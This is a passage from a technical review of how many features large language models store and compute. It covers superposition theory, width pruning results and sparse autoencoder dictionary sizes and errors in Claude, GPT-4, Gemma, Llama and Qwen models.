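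Compression tests this more directly, because it removes many dimensions from the whole model. *SliceGPT* (2024) rotates each layer's coordinates to line up with the principal directions, which leaves the output unchanged if the neighbouring matrices undo the rotation. It then deletes the directions with the least variance, along with the matching rows and columns of the matrices. The table shows the resulting increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text, calculated from the paper's figures.

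| Model | 10% of width removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 6% | 24% | 59% |
| OPT 1.3B | 3% | 12% | 31% |
| OPT 13B | 1% | 5% | 12% |
| OPT 66B | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 8% | 21% | 48% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 7% | 19% | 43% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 11% | 28% | 52% |

Larger OPT models tolerate the removal of low-variance dimensions much better than smaller ones, which suggests that they have more dispensable dimensions. LLaMA-2 shows no such trend in relative perplexity. *SliceGPT* concludes that its method works better as models grow, and the absolute increase in perplexity is indeed smaller for LLaMA-2 70B than for 7B. But the 70B model starts from a lower perplexity, and its relative increase, which corresponds to the added loss per token, is slightly larger. On question-answering and similar tests, larger models in both families lost less accuracy.

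Choosing which directions to delete by variance alone may also make models look less tolerant of deletion than they are. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) estimate the damage from removing a direction by multiplying its variance (without subtracting the mean) by the output's sensitivity to it. By this measure, a low-variance direction is worth keeping if the output depends on it strongly. When they removed 30% of the width from Llama 3.2 3B, using this measure instead of variance alone reduced the divergence between the pruned and original models' predictions from 1.58 to 0.94, and perplexity from 57 to 30. The original model's perplexity was 12.

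Their results show no clear advantage for larger models either. With 30% removed, the divergence was 1.43 in Llama 3.1 8B, higher than in the 3B model. It was nearly the same in Mistral 7B (0.91) and the larger Mistral Nemo (0.89). On school mathematics problems, however, removing 20% lowered the 8B Llama model's score by 10 percentage points and the 3B model's by 12.

Xu found a similar problem with choosing which directions to remove by how strongly the readout amplifies them. In all ten models, removing the least amplified 5, 10 or 20% from the readout increased the loss more than removing random directions. When Xu ranked the same directions by their effect on the predicted probabilities, removing the lowest-ranked 10 or 20% increased the loss less than random removal in every model.

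Even the small losses in OPT 66B do not prove that the deleted dimensions were idle. Average perplexity can barely change when a model loses a specific ability. Kuleshova and colleagues, for example, nearly eliminated copying in Qwen3-8B with little effect on ordinary text. A stricter test would remove the same fraction of each model's width, then compare small and large models on rare knowledge, long prompts and less common languages.

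## How many features can a layer store and compute with?

In theory, the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number it can compute grows only about as fast as its parameter count. Doubling the width could therefore square the number of features stored but would at most roughly quadruple the number computed. Both are theoretical limits, and the evidence on how trained models use the added capacity is much weaker.

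### How much directions overlap

A d-dimensional space has room for only d perpendicular directions, but for far more nearly perpendicular ones. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096 and 0.011 at 8,192.

These overlaps add up when many features are active. Suppose a model stores each feature along a random direction, and 100 features are active at strength 1. A probe for an inactive feature should read zero, but it picks up 100 small overlaps with random signs. These partly cancel, leaving a typical error of √(100/d), where d is the layer's width. The error is 0.16 at a width of 4,096 and 0.11 at 8,192.

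If a reading above 0.5 counts as a detection, the probe will be wrong about once in 1,500 cases at the narrower width and once in 330,000 at the wider one. With a million features, that is about 690 false detections per activation at the narrower width and three at the wider one. A wider model could therefore store the same features and read them far more reliably.

No arrangement of directions can avoid overlap altogether. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical lower bound for m unit vectors in d dimensions:

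largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

When m is much larger than d, the right-hand side is close to 1/√d, the typical overlap of random vectors. Some pairs of random vectors overlap more than this. Among a million random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.11. The overlap of every pair can equal the lower bound only if m is at most d(d + 1)/2, which is 8.4 million at a width of 4,096 and 33.6 million at 8,192.

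### Storage with and without linear probes

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculate how wide a layer must be to store m features when at most k are active at once. In their model, the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. The width needed depends on how a decoder recovers the values.

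| Decoder | Width needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) is enough |
| One linear probe per feature, with error below ε | k² log(m)/ε² is enough, and for a fixed ε at least k² log(m/k)/log k is necessary |

The first formula is an established result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse data from few measurements. It is close to the number of bits needed to specify which features are active. Specifying 100 active features out of a million takes about 1,470 bits, and k log₂(m/k) gives 1,330.

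Linear probes work if the overlap between every pair of directions is below ε/k, because at most k features are active and their total interference then stays below ε. Random vectors have overlaps this small once d is roughly log(m)/(ε/k)², which gives the formula in the table.

Proving that linear probes need this much width is harder, because a probe does not have to point along the feature it reads. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). These directions overlap heavily, but the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy", both without interference. Interference depends on the overlap between each probe and the other features' directions.

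Garg and colleagues therefore consider an m × m table of every probe's response to every feature. Its rank is at most d, because all the information passes through d dimensions. A low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. They apply this fact to many subsets of the features to show that if d is too small, some probe responds to at least 2k other features, and each of these responses is larger than ε/k in magnitude. At least k of them have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together. Adding to each probe a bias and a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, does not avoid this problem.

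At a fixed k and ε, the sufficient width for linear probes is proportional to log m. Doubling d therefore doubles log m, which squares m, so a layer with room for a million features would gain room for a trillion. A model could also use the extra width in other ways:

| Use of a doubled width | Linear probes | Any decoder |
|---|---|---|
| More stored features | m becomes m² | m becomes m²/k |
| More features active at once | k rises by about 40% | k slightly more than doubles |
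| More accurate readings | ε falls by about 30% | already exact in the ideal case |

The k² factor arises because the probes must work for every combination of k features, including those whose overlaps all add up in the same direction. In the earlier example, 100 overlaps of 0.016 gave a typical error of 0.16, but the error would be 1.6 if they all had the same sign. Average accuracy can therefore be much better than the guarantee, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) uses a different standard of reliability and finds that capacity at a fixed width is exponential in d/k, a much weaker dependence on k than in Garg and colleagues' guarantee.

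### Present but not linearly readable

The gap between the two formulas means that an activation can contain features that no linear probe can read reliably. Suppose a model has a billion features and 100 are active at once. Ignoring the unknown constants, a general decoder needs a width of about 1,600, while linear probes need at least 35,000. The widths of Llama 3 8B (4,096) and Llama 3 405B (16,384) fall between these figures. The constants could change the figures a lot, and a probe that fails on some combinations of features may still work on nearly all ordinary text.

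Shi and colleagues use a small example to show that the choice of decoder matters. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single dimension, and the activation is h = f(1) − f(2). If each is active 1% of the time, a ReLU applied to h recovers about 99% of the variance of f(1), because it fails only when both features are active. The best linear estimate recovers 50%. A researcher using the linear estimate might conclude that the model had only partly stored the feature. But a linear classifier that detects whether f(1) is active could do as well as the ReLU by placing a threshold at h = 0.5, so a poor linear fit does not always mean that linear classification would fail.

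Some information about which features are active cannot be recovered by any decoder. If three features have directions in a plane at 120° to one another, a ReLU decoder can recover any one of them exactly when only that feature is active. But when all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, which is the same activation as when none is active.

There is some reason to expect models to keep important features linearly readable. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer starts by taking a dot product with its input, so other kinds of features would be hard to use in one step, though several layers could decode them together. Garg and colleagues leave more powerful decoders, such as two-layer networks, for future work.

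### Does less interference explain why wider models predict better?

Liu and colleagues argue that reduced interference is an important reason why larger models have lower loss. They trained a variant of the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress 1,000 or more features, some common and others rare, into d dimensions. They controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. Positive weight decay made the network drop rare features, and negative weight decay pushed every feature's vector towards a length of 1.

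In weak superposition, the network stores the most common features almost without interference and ignores the rest. The loss comes from the ignored features, so it depends on how common they are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss ideally falls with the width d as 1/d^(α − 1). With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

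In strong superposition, the network stores every feature and the loss comes from overlaps between them. A feature's squared error is proportional to its squared overlap with the active features, which averages about 1/d for a layer of width d. The loss therefore also falls as 1/d, so doubling the width halves it. This held for several frequency distributions, but with α above about 1.5 the loss fell faster, roughly as 1/d^(2(α − 1)).

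To test the idea in language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and its readout vector as the feature's direction. They examined OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The mean squared overlap between readout vectors fell roughly as 1/d. They then fitted the models' losses with

loss = C/d^a + constant

where the constant depends on the model family and the test text. The best fit was a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. Published results for Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

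The match is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues object that it does not identify the mechanism. The overlap measurements cover only the readout, with tokens as proxies for features, and provide little evidence about interference elsewhere in the network. A stronger test would be whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when a researcher alters the width or the feature frequencies.

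Another reason the overlap result is weak evidence is that random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d. Other mechanisms can also produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues note that *A Resource Model For Neural Scaling Law* also predicts a loss proportional to 1/width, because a wider network can average the noise of more neurons doing the same job. They think this applies mainly to models with excess capacity.

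Depth is a further complication because the larger models in these families are usually deeper as well as wider. Kaplan and colleagues compared a shallow model with a much deeper one that was just over a third as wide, and the two had almost the same loss. The fitted formula predicts that the wider model's width-dependent loss should have been about 60% lower. The theory is consistent with this result only if having so few layers raised the wider model's loss by nearly as much as the extra width lowered it. Liu and colleagues allow for a separate loss from depth but don't know its form, so the fit cannot isolate the effect of width.

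### More directions or less overlap?

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimates how many directions real models have room for, and finds that larger models tend to favour less overlap over more directions. The method has three steps:

1. Measure the cosine similarity between every pair of token embeddings, which is their dot product after rescaling both to length 1.
2. Take the mean similarity plus two standard deviations as ε, the overlap the model tolerates between unrelated directions.
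3. Estimate how many directions fit in d dimensions with no overlap above ε.

For the third step, Guha used an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in up to 4,096 dimensions. A formula with one fitted constant matched the results well:

m ≤ d × exp(d ε² / 1.293)

Guha estimates that Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an ε of 0.0645, has room for about 40 million directions. This estimate uses a version of the formula with four fitted constants. The simpler version gives about 2.2 billion. Both versions fit the data closely, but their estimates differ so much because they extrapolate far beyond 32,000 vectors. Guha considers the absolute numbers unreliable but comparisons between models informative.

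The estimate is also very sensitive to ε. At a width of 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 increases the estimated capacity from 240 million to 200 trillion directions. Allowing slightly more overlap would therefore give a model many more directions, but among models with ε below 0.1, wider models generally had lower values of ε. Guha suggests that larger models may need more reliable readings, may have no use for more directions, or may differ for some unrelated reason.

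Simple geometry could also explain the trend. By Guha's definition, random vectors have an ε of 2/√d, which falls from 0.031 at a width of 4,096 to 0.022 at 8,192 without any training. If trained models followed the same 1/√d pattern, the number of directions given by the simpler formula would grow only in proportion to width, whereas it could grow exponentially at a fixed overlap.

The evidence for the trend is thin as well. Only a few of the models have widths above 6,000, and Llama 2 is a counterexample, since its 70B version is twice as wide as the 7B version but has an ε of almost 0.1. The approach also assumes that features can overlap as much as token embeddings do, which Guha presents as a hypothesis. Many models, mostly ones that use the same table for embedding and readout, have an ε above 0.2, where the formula gives meaningless results.

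### Computing features takes parameters

Each layer has to compute new features as well as store existing ones. A simple example is the logical AND of "in French" and "a question", which is active only when both are. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x(1) + x(2) − 1), where x(1) and x(2) are 1 if the corresponding input feature is active and 0 otherwise. A network that computes many such features can use fewer neurons by sharing them among features, but it still needs parameters to specify which features to compute.

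*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) derives a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs by counting the sets of outputs it might have to compute. Suppose a network has 1,000 input features and must compute 10,000 ANDs of two features each, in a given order. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying each AND takes about 19 bits, and specifying the whole list takes about 189,000 bits. If the same architecture can compute any such list when only its parameters change, the parameters must contain at least that many bits. At 8 bits per parameter, this requires about 24,000 parameters, or a square matrix about 154 neurons wide. If the order of the outputs doesn't matter, specifying the list takes only about 71,000 bits.

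In general, computing m features takes on the order of m log m bits of parameters. A network with a fixed number of d × d layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter can therefore compute at most about d²/log d features. The bound holds even if the network is wrong on a sizeable minority of the relevant inputs. Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to this limit, computing m features with about √m × log m neurons. They conclude that parameter count is a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

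If that is right, the limits on storage and computation grow very differently in real models. Llama 3 70B is twice as wide as the 8B model, so its linear storage limit could be the square of the smaller model's. It has almost nine times the parameters, which would raise the limit on computed features only about eightfold. The two gpt-oss models have the same width, but the larger has 5.6 times the parameters, enough to raise the limit on computed features about fivefold. Much of the capacity that a developer adds with more experts could therefore go into computing features, without increasing the number that the residual stream can store.

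### When a simple rule needs fewer neurons

The counting bound applies to networks that must be able to compute an arbitrary list of features. A particular list can require far fewer resources if a short rule describes it. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the AND of every possible pair of m inputs.

In their simplest network, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are active. A probe finds the AND of two inputs by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Other active inputs can also activate some of these neurons, but this is rare when few inputs are active, and averaging reduces the error further. Even if the m inputs are in superposition, the required width grows only about as fast as √m, while the number of pairs grows as m². This is possible because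 the network computes the AND of every pair, so it doesn't have to encode which pairs to compute. *The Ball and the Box* similarly finds that, in wide enough layers, reliably computing an AND takes no more capacity than recovering its inputs.

Errors can build up when a network chains many such steps, so Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with correction layers that reduce errors in the activation. This lets a network of width d imitate a logical circuit about d^1.5 features wide, ignoring logarithmic factors, so doubling the network's width would multiply the circuit's width by about 2.8. They also estimate informally that a network can store and compute with about d² features, or about 17 million at a width of 4,096. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's higher, near-quadratic capacity to thresholding after each stage, which removes small errors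 completely.

None of these results gives a usable feature count for a language model, because they cover only features that are either on or off and omit factors that can be enormous. For one version of the all-pairs network, Shi and colleagues calculate that a logarithmic factor alone reaches 25 billion with a million inputs. The resources needed for Adler and Shavit's construction grow by a factor of about k × 2^k when k features are active, so it is useless when 100 are active.

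### Does training produce these computations?

Training does not always find solutions that share neurons, even when they exist. Shi and colleagues review experiments on networks with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 features. The first network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But a later study found that the task also accidentally mixed the features linearly, and the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

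A third study removed the mixing, and a network trained on squared error again handled half of the features and dropped the rest. Training on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, made the network spread its errors almost evenly over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Whether a network computes in superposition may therefore depend on its training objective as much as on its size.

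Researchers could also overestimate how many computed features a model uses. Hänni and colleagues prove that, even with random weights, a sufficiently wide layer lets a linear probe read the AND of every pair of inputs. A probe could therefore detect "a question in French" in a model that never uses that combination. Wider layers make such readings more accurate, so the number of features a probe can find may rise with width even if the number the model uses stays the same.

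## How many features have been found, and how much do the counts miss?

Nobody knows how many features a large language model has. In 2024, researchers found about 12 million candidates in one layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and about 15 million in one layer of OpenAI's GPT-4. Both numbers depend on the size of the dictionary the researchers chose to train, and both dictionaries left part of each activation unexplained.

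### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation x from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry has a direction in activation space. An encoder first gives every entry a strength: it takes the dot product of x with weights learned for that entry, adds a learned constant, and sets negative results to zero. A decoder then multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to give a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise

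|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of all strengths)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths, which fixes the number of active entries directly. Training uses no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what an entry stands for, usually from the texts that activate it most.

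The researcher chooses the number of dictionary entries before training starts, so a dictionary with a million entries will return up to a million directions whether the model has ten thousand features or ten billion. Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the count is right either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active entry each, but researchers would learn nothing from it about the model's structure.

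An entry can also have a clear meaning without being something the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. In many settings, a language model could explain the entries from the random copies about as well as those from the trained models. Entries from the random copies tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Some interpretable entries may therefore reflect patterns in the text that any network would pass along.

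### Anthropic's 34 million entries

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Many entries were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Entries | Dead | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

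A dictionary 32 times as large had only about 11 times as many live entries. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

Some of the additional entries were finer versions of old ones. The smallest dictionary had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes a count of features ambiguous even when every entry is meaningful. Other entries were new, such as a group about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

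Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in text. A concept had an even chance of an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

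The reconstruction can still preserve a concept that has no entry of its own. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-entry dictionary on GPT-4, using a layer five sixths of the way through. In their tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of entries died. They reduced this to 7% in the largest dictionary by starting each entry's encoder weights as a copy of its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead entries to rebuild the remaining error. This left their dictionary with more live entries than Anthropic's, which was twice as large, so a high death rate doesn't mean that a model has run out of features.

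They also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of entries n and the number active at once, k. The error is relative to always predicting the average activation. With k = 32, their formula works out to

error ≈ 1.5/n^0.163 + 0.20

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many dictionary entries. The second term doesn't depend on n, so by this fit even a dictionary of unlimited size would leave 20% of the variance unexplained. Allowing 128 active entries lowers that share only to about 18%.

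A modest reconstruction error can raise a model's loss substantially. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, where setting the activation to zero counts as 0%. Even poor reconstructions score well on this scale because setting the residual stream to zero raises the loss so much.

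Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This is the most direct evidence that larger models are harder to decompose. It doesn't establish that they have more features in total, because every dictionary in the comparison used only 32 entries at a time. If a larger model has more features active at once, 32 entries will leave more of them out, however large the dictionary is.

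### Dictionaries since 2024

Most dictionaries released for open models are much smaller than the two from 2024. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of four public collections (Llama Scope, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope) alongside its own for Qwen3 models. The largest size listed is 256,000 entries, but Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) used Gemma Scope dictionaries with up to a million in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

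| Dictionary | Year | Model | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| Gemma Scope | 2024 | Gemma 2 | 1 million |
| Llama Scope | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2025 | Gemma 3 | 256,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B (attention output) | 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope | 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 80,000 |
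| He and colleagues | 2026 | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 65,000 |

The "millions" in the Qwen3 paper's title come from adding up many dictionaries. For Qwen3-1.7B alone, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of two sizes at three positions in each of 28 layers, which gives about 6.9 million entries at each sparsity setting. Many of these entries probably describe the same features at different points in the model. *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026) still used dictionaries of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 entries.

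The compute required is one likely reason. For a layer of width 4,096, the encoder and decoder of a 16-million-entry dictionary together have more than 130 billion parameters, about sixteen times as many as Llama 3 8B.

Even the small dictionaries contain useful entries. He et al. found one in Qwen3-4B linked to refusing requests. Adding its direction to the residual stream raised the share of unsafe prompts the model refused from 69% to 95% on one test set, while adding a random entry's direction lowered it to 2%. But refusals of safe prompts also rose, from 3% to 52%, so the entry seems to encode refusal more than danger.

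A larger dictionary isn't always better. With the same number of active entries, the 65,000-entry dictionaries for attention outputs preserved the model's performance less consistently across layers than the 16,000-entry ones. He and colleagues suggest that splitting and absorption may be the cause. In absorption, a specific entry replaces a broader one on some inputs. For example, an entry for animals might stop responding to dogs once dogs have their own entry.

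The features a dictionary finds also depend on the unit of text it is trained on. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes many entries as "boring" because they track syntax or particular tokens. When Anthropic's researchers trained a dictionary on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation, the dictionary identified a wrong answer to a number puzzle, while the strongest entries of the usual token-by-token dictionary were about digits and arithmetic. A judge model chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77% of the time, although they were less accurate for matching a description to the right turn out of ten (74% against 95%).

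### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues studied the error x − x̂ in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error from the activation, then tested it on 97,000 others. The linear error is the part this map predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary.

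Missing directions would make the error predictable in this way. If a dictionary has no entry for some direction, its error will contain the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can compute. The table gives the unexplained share of the variance for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with about 60 active entries, calculated from the fitted curves.

| Entries | Total unexplained | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
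|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

A dictionary 64 times as large halved the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. A middle layer of Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat, although there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

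Engels and colleagues also trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The dictionaries left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the entries learned from the linear error were about five percentage points more interpretable. These differences are in the direction expected if the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, but they are small.

Putting either part back into the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to the part's size, so the nonlinear error affects the model's performance. But this is weak evidence about what that error contains, because restoring any part of an activation brings the activation closer to its normal value.

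The name "nonlinear error" can also mislead. The error is x − x̂, and x is a linear function of itself, so all the nonlinearity comes from the reconstruction x̂. A large nonlinear error means that the autoencoder makes mistakes no linear map can correct, but it doesn't imply that the model stores information in a nonlinear form.

Even an ordinary feature can count as nonlinear error if the dictionary lacks it. In the earlier example, two rare features share one dimension, with h = f(1) − f(2). A dictionary with an entry for only the first would leave the second as its error, and a linear map could predict only half of that error's variance. But if such missing features caused most of the nonlinear error, that error should have shrunk as the dictionary grew, unless the features are all too rare for a million entries to capture.

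### Rare features

The evidence for a vast number of undiscovered features comes mostly from what models know. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) notes that the largest Claude dictionary had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, so Claude could have a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contains, or more. This argument assumes that each place has its own feature, but a model could also represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, type and name.

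Most of a model's features could be rare and still account for very little of the variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained. Suppose a dictionary is missing a billion features, each active on one token in a billion. On average, one of them is active per token. If 300 other features of similar strength are active at the same time, the missing billion account for roughly 0.3% of the variance. So if the dictionary leaves 20% unexplained, most of that comes from much more common features or from something else. The same arithmetic means a dictionary could explain 99% of the variance and omit most of a model's features.

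A researcher could test whether rare features cause the remaining error by training a dictionary on text where those features are common, such as San Francisco restaurant reviews. If they do, the new dictionary should sharply reduce the error on that subject, and its new entries should still work on other text that mentions the same places.

### Curved and multidimensional features

A sparse autoencoder is designed to represent each feature as a single direction, but some features need several dimensions. A model might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. One entry cannot cover a circle, so the autoencoder spreads several entries around it.

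In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) asked whether feature manifolds, the curved surfaces on which multidimensional features lie, could use up a dictionary's entries. When they trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added dozens of entries. Training might therefore use extra entries to cover a common curved feature more finely instead of finding a rarer feature. In a simulation with one curved feature and many ordinary ones, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

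Whether this happens depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and the loss on a feature falls as 1/n^β when n entries cover it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many entries would find only five times as many features.

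The values for real models are uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured how often entries are active in two Gemma Scope dictionaries and found that frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of 0.57 to 0.74. They infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. In their formula, however, the exponent is 1 + α, so these measurements would make α negative and put the dictionaries in the harmless case.

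Other evidence suggests that curved features don't take up most dictionary entries. The circle experiment used points at a fixed distance from the centre, whereas real features vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance vary, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension. They also looked in Gemma Scope for tightly packed entries, which would suggest that many entries cover one surface, and found few. In the dictionary they examined closely, the nearest neighbours of the tightly packed entries were all dead.

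Curved features could still inflate the count by a moderate factor. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes dictionaries whose entries are small subspaces instead of single directions. In the image model DINOv3, each subspace could have up to 16 dimensions, but most concepts effectively used two to four. If language models were similar and each dimension took two single-direction entries, 12 million live entries would correspond to 1.5 to 3 million concepts.

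Training the same kind of dictionary on a language model would test whether shape explains the remainder. If it does, the nonlinear error should fall when the entries are subspaces, even with the same total number of active dimensions.

### Entries that are active much of the time

Some dictionary entries are active on 10–50% of tokens, even though the method is designed to find rare features. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether these dense entries are artifacts of training. They took a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense entries, and trained a new dictionary on what was left, which had almost no dense entries. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary entries had no such effect, so the dense entries seem to reflect real signals present in much of the text.

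Several kinds of feature have an identifiable role. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a particular letter. One pair helps regulate how confident the prediction is, through the same rescaling step that entropy neurons use. Another group changes meaning with the text, so a fixed label for one of these features would be wrong in most contexts. For example, one pair switched between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one passage, and between healthcare and a press conference in another.

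Dense entries also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An entry's strength cannot be negative, so it takes two entries to represent both directions along one line, and counting entries counts that line twice.

Dense signals like these could contribute to the remainder because they use up the limited number of active entries on each token. They would probably appear as linear error, since each lies along a fixed direction. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a few always-available directions outside the sparsity limit. If dense signals are responsible, these directions should remove much of the linear error that remains in very large dictionaries.

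### Training failure

Part of the remainder may come from poorly optimised autoencoders. Wang and colleagues found that dead entries in Llama Scope were most common where activations had a low effective rank, especially in attention outputs. An entry that starts in a random direction may point mostly into space the activations hardly use, and never become active. When the researchers started the entries inside the leading principal directions and also changed the optimiser, the share of dead entries in a million-entry dictionary fell from 87% to below 1%.

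A better encoder also helps, but it mostly reduces the linear error. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope directions fixed and used a slower search to choose the active entries for each activation. Extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary, the total error fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. The linear error, which had seemed permanent, fell from 6.4% to 1.9%, while the nonlinear error fell only from 12.2% to 11.7%. Dense signals are therefore a less convincing explanation for the linear error, although all these limits come from extrapolating a curve.

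The slower search doesn't rule out training failure as a cause of the nonlinear error, because the dictionary's directions could be wrong. Comparing repeated training runs would help test this. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matches entries across three dictionaries trained from different random starting points and finds some that recur. If runs that reconstruct equally well produce mostly different entries, those entries are a poor guide to what the model contains. Error that stays the same across runs and training methods is more likely to come from the model or from assumptions the methods share.

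### Does the remainder grow with model size?

The total error probably grows as models get larger if the dictionary stays the same size, as it did in the GPT-4 family. Nobody seems to have measured how the linear and nonlinear parts of that error change across a family of models under matched conditions.

Heap and colleagues come fairly close to a controlled comparison of model sizes. They used one recipe to train dictionaries on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured the explained variance. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the model's width, with 32 active at a time. But every dictionary received the same 100 million tokens, so the larger ones had less data per entry, and the study did not divide the error into parts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also reports explained variance for three Pythia sizes, but it used different dictionary settings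 for each and measured the variance on the same data used to fit the dictionaries. Engels and colleagues did divide the error in two sizes of Gemma 2, but they were studying the effect of dictionary size, not model size.

A proper comparison would use one family of models, the same text and the same relative depth, and vary both the dictionary size and the number of active entries. If the larger model's extra error were linear and disappeared with a larger dictionary, missing features would be the likely cause. If it disappeared only with more active entries, the larger model would be using more features at once. A nonlinear error that grew with model size and remained after both changes would be the most worrying result, because training larger dictionaries of the same kind would not remove it.

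*SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several language models, then attaches a new model by training only that model's encoder, decoder and biases, with the shared entries frozen. A researcher could build the dictionary from small models and attach a larger model from the same family. The remaining error would estimate how much of the larger model's activations the smaller models' features cannot describe.

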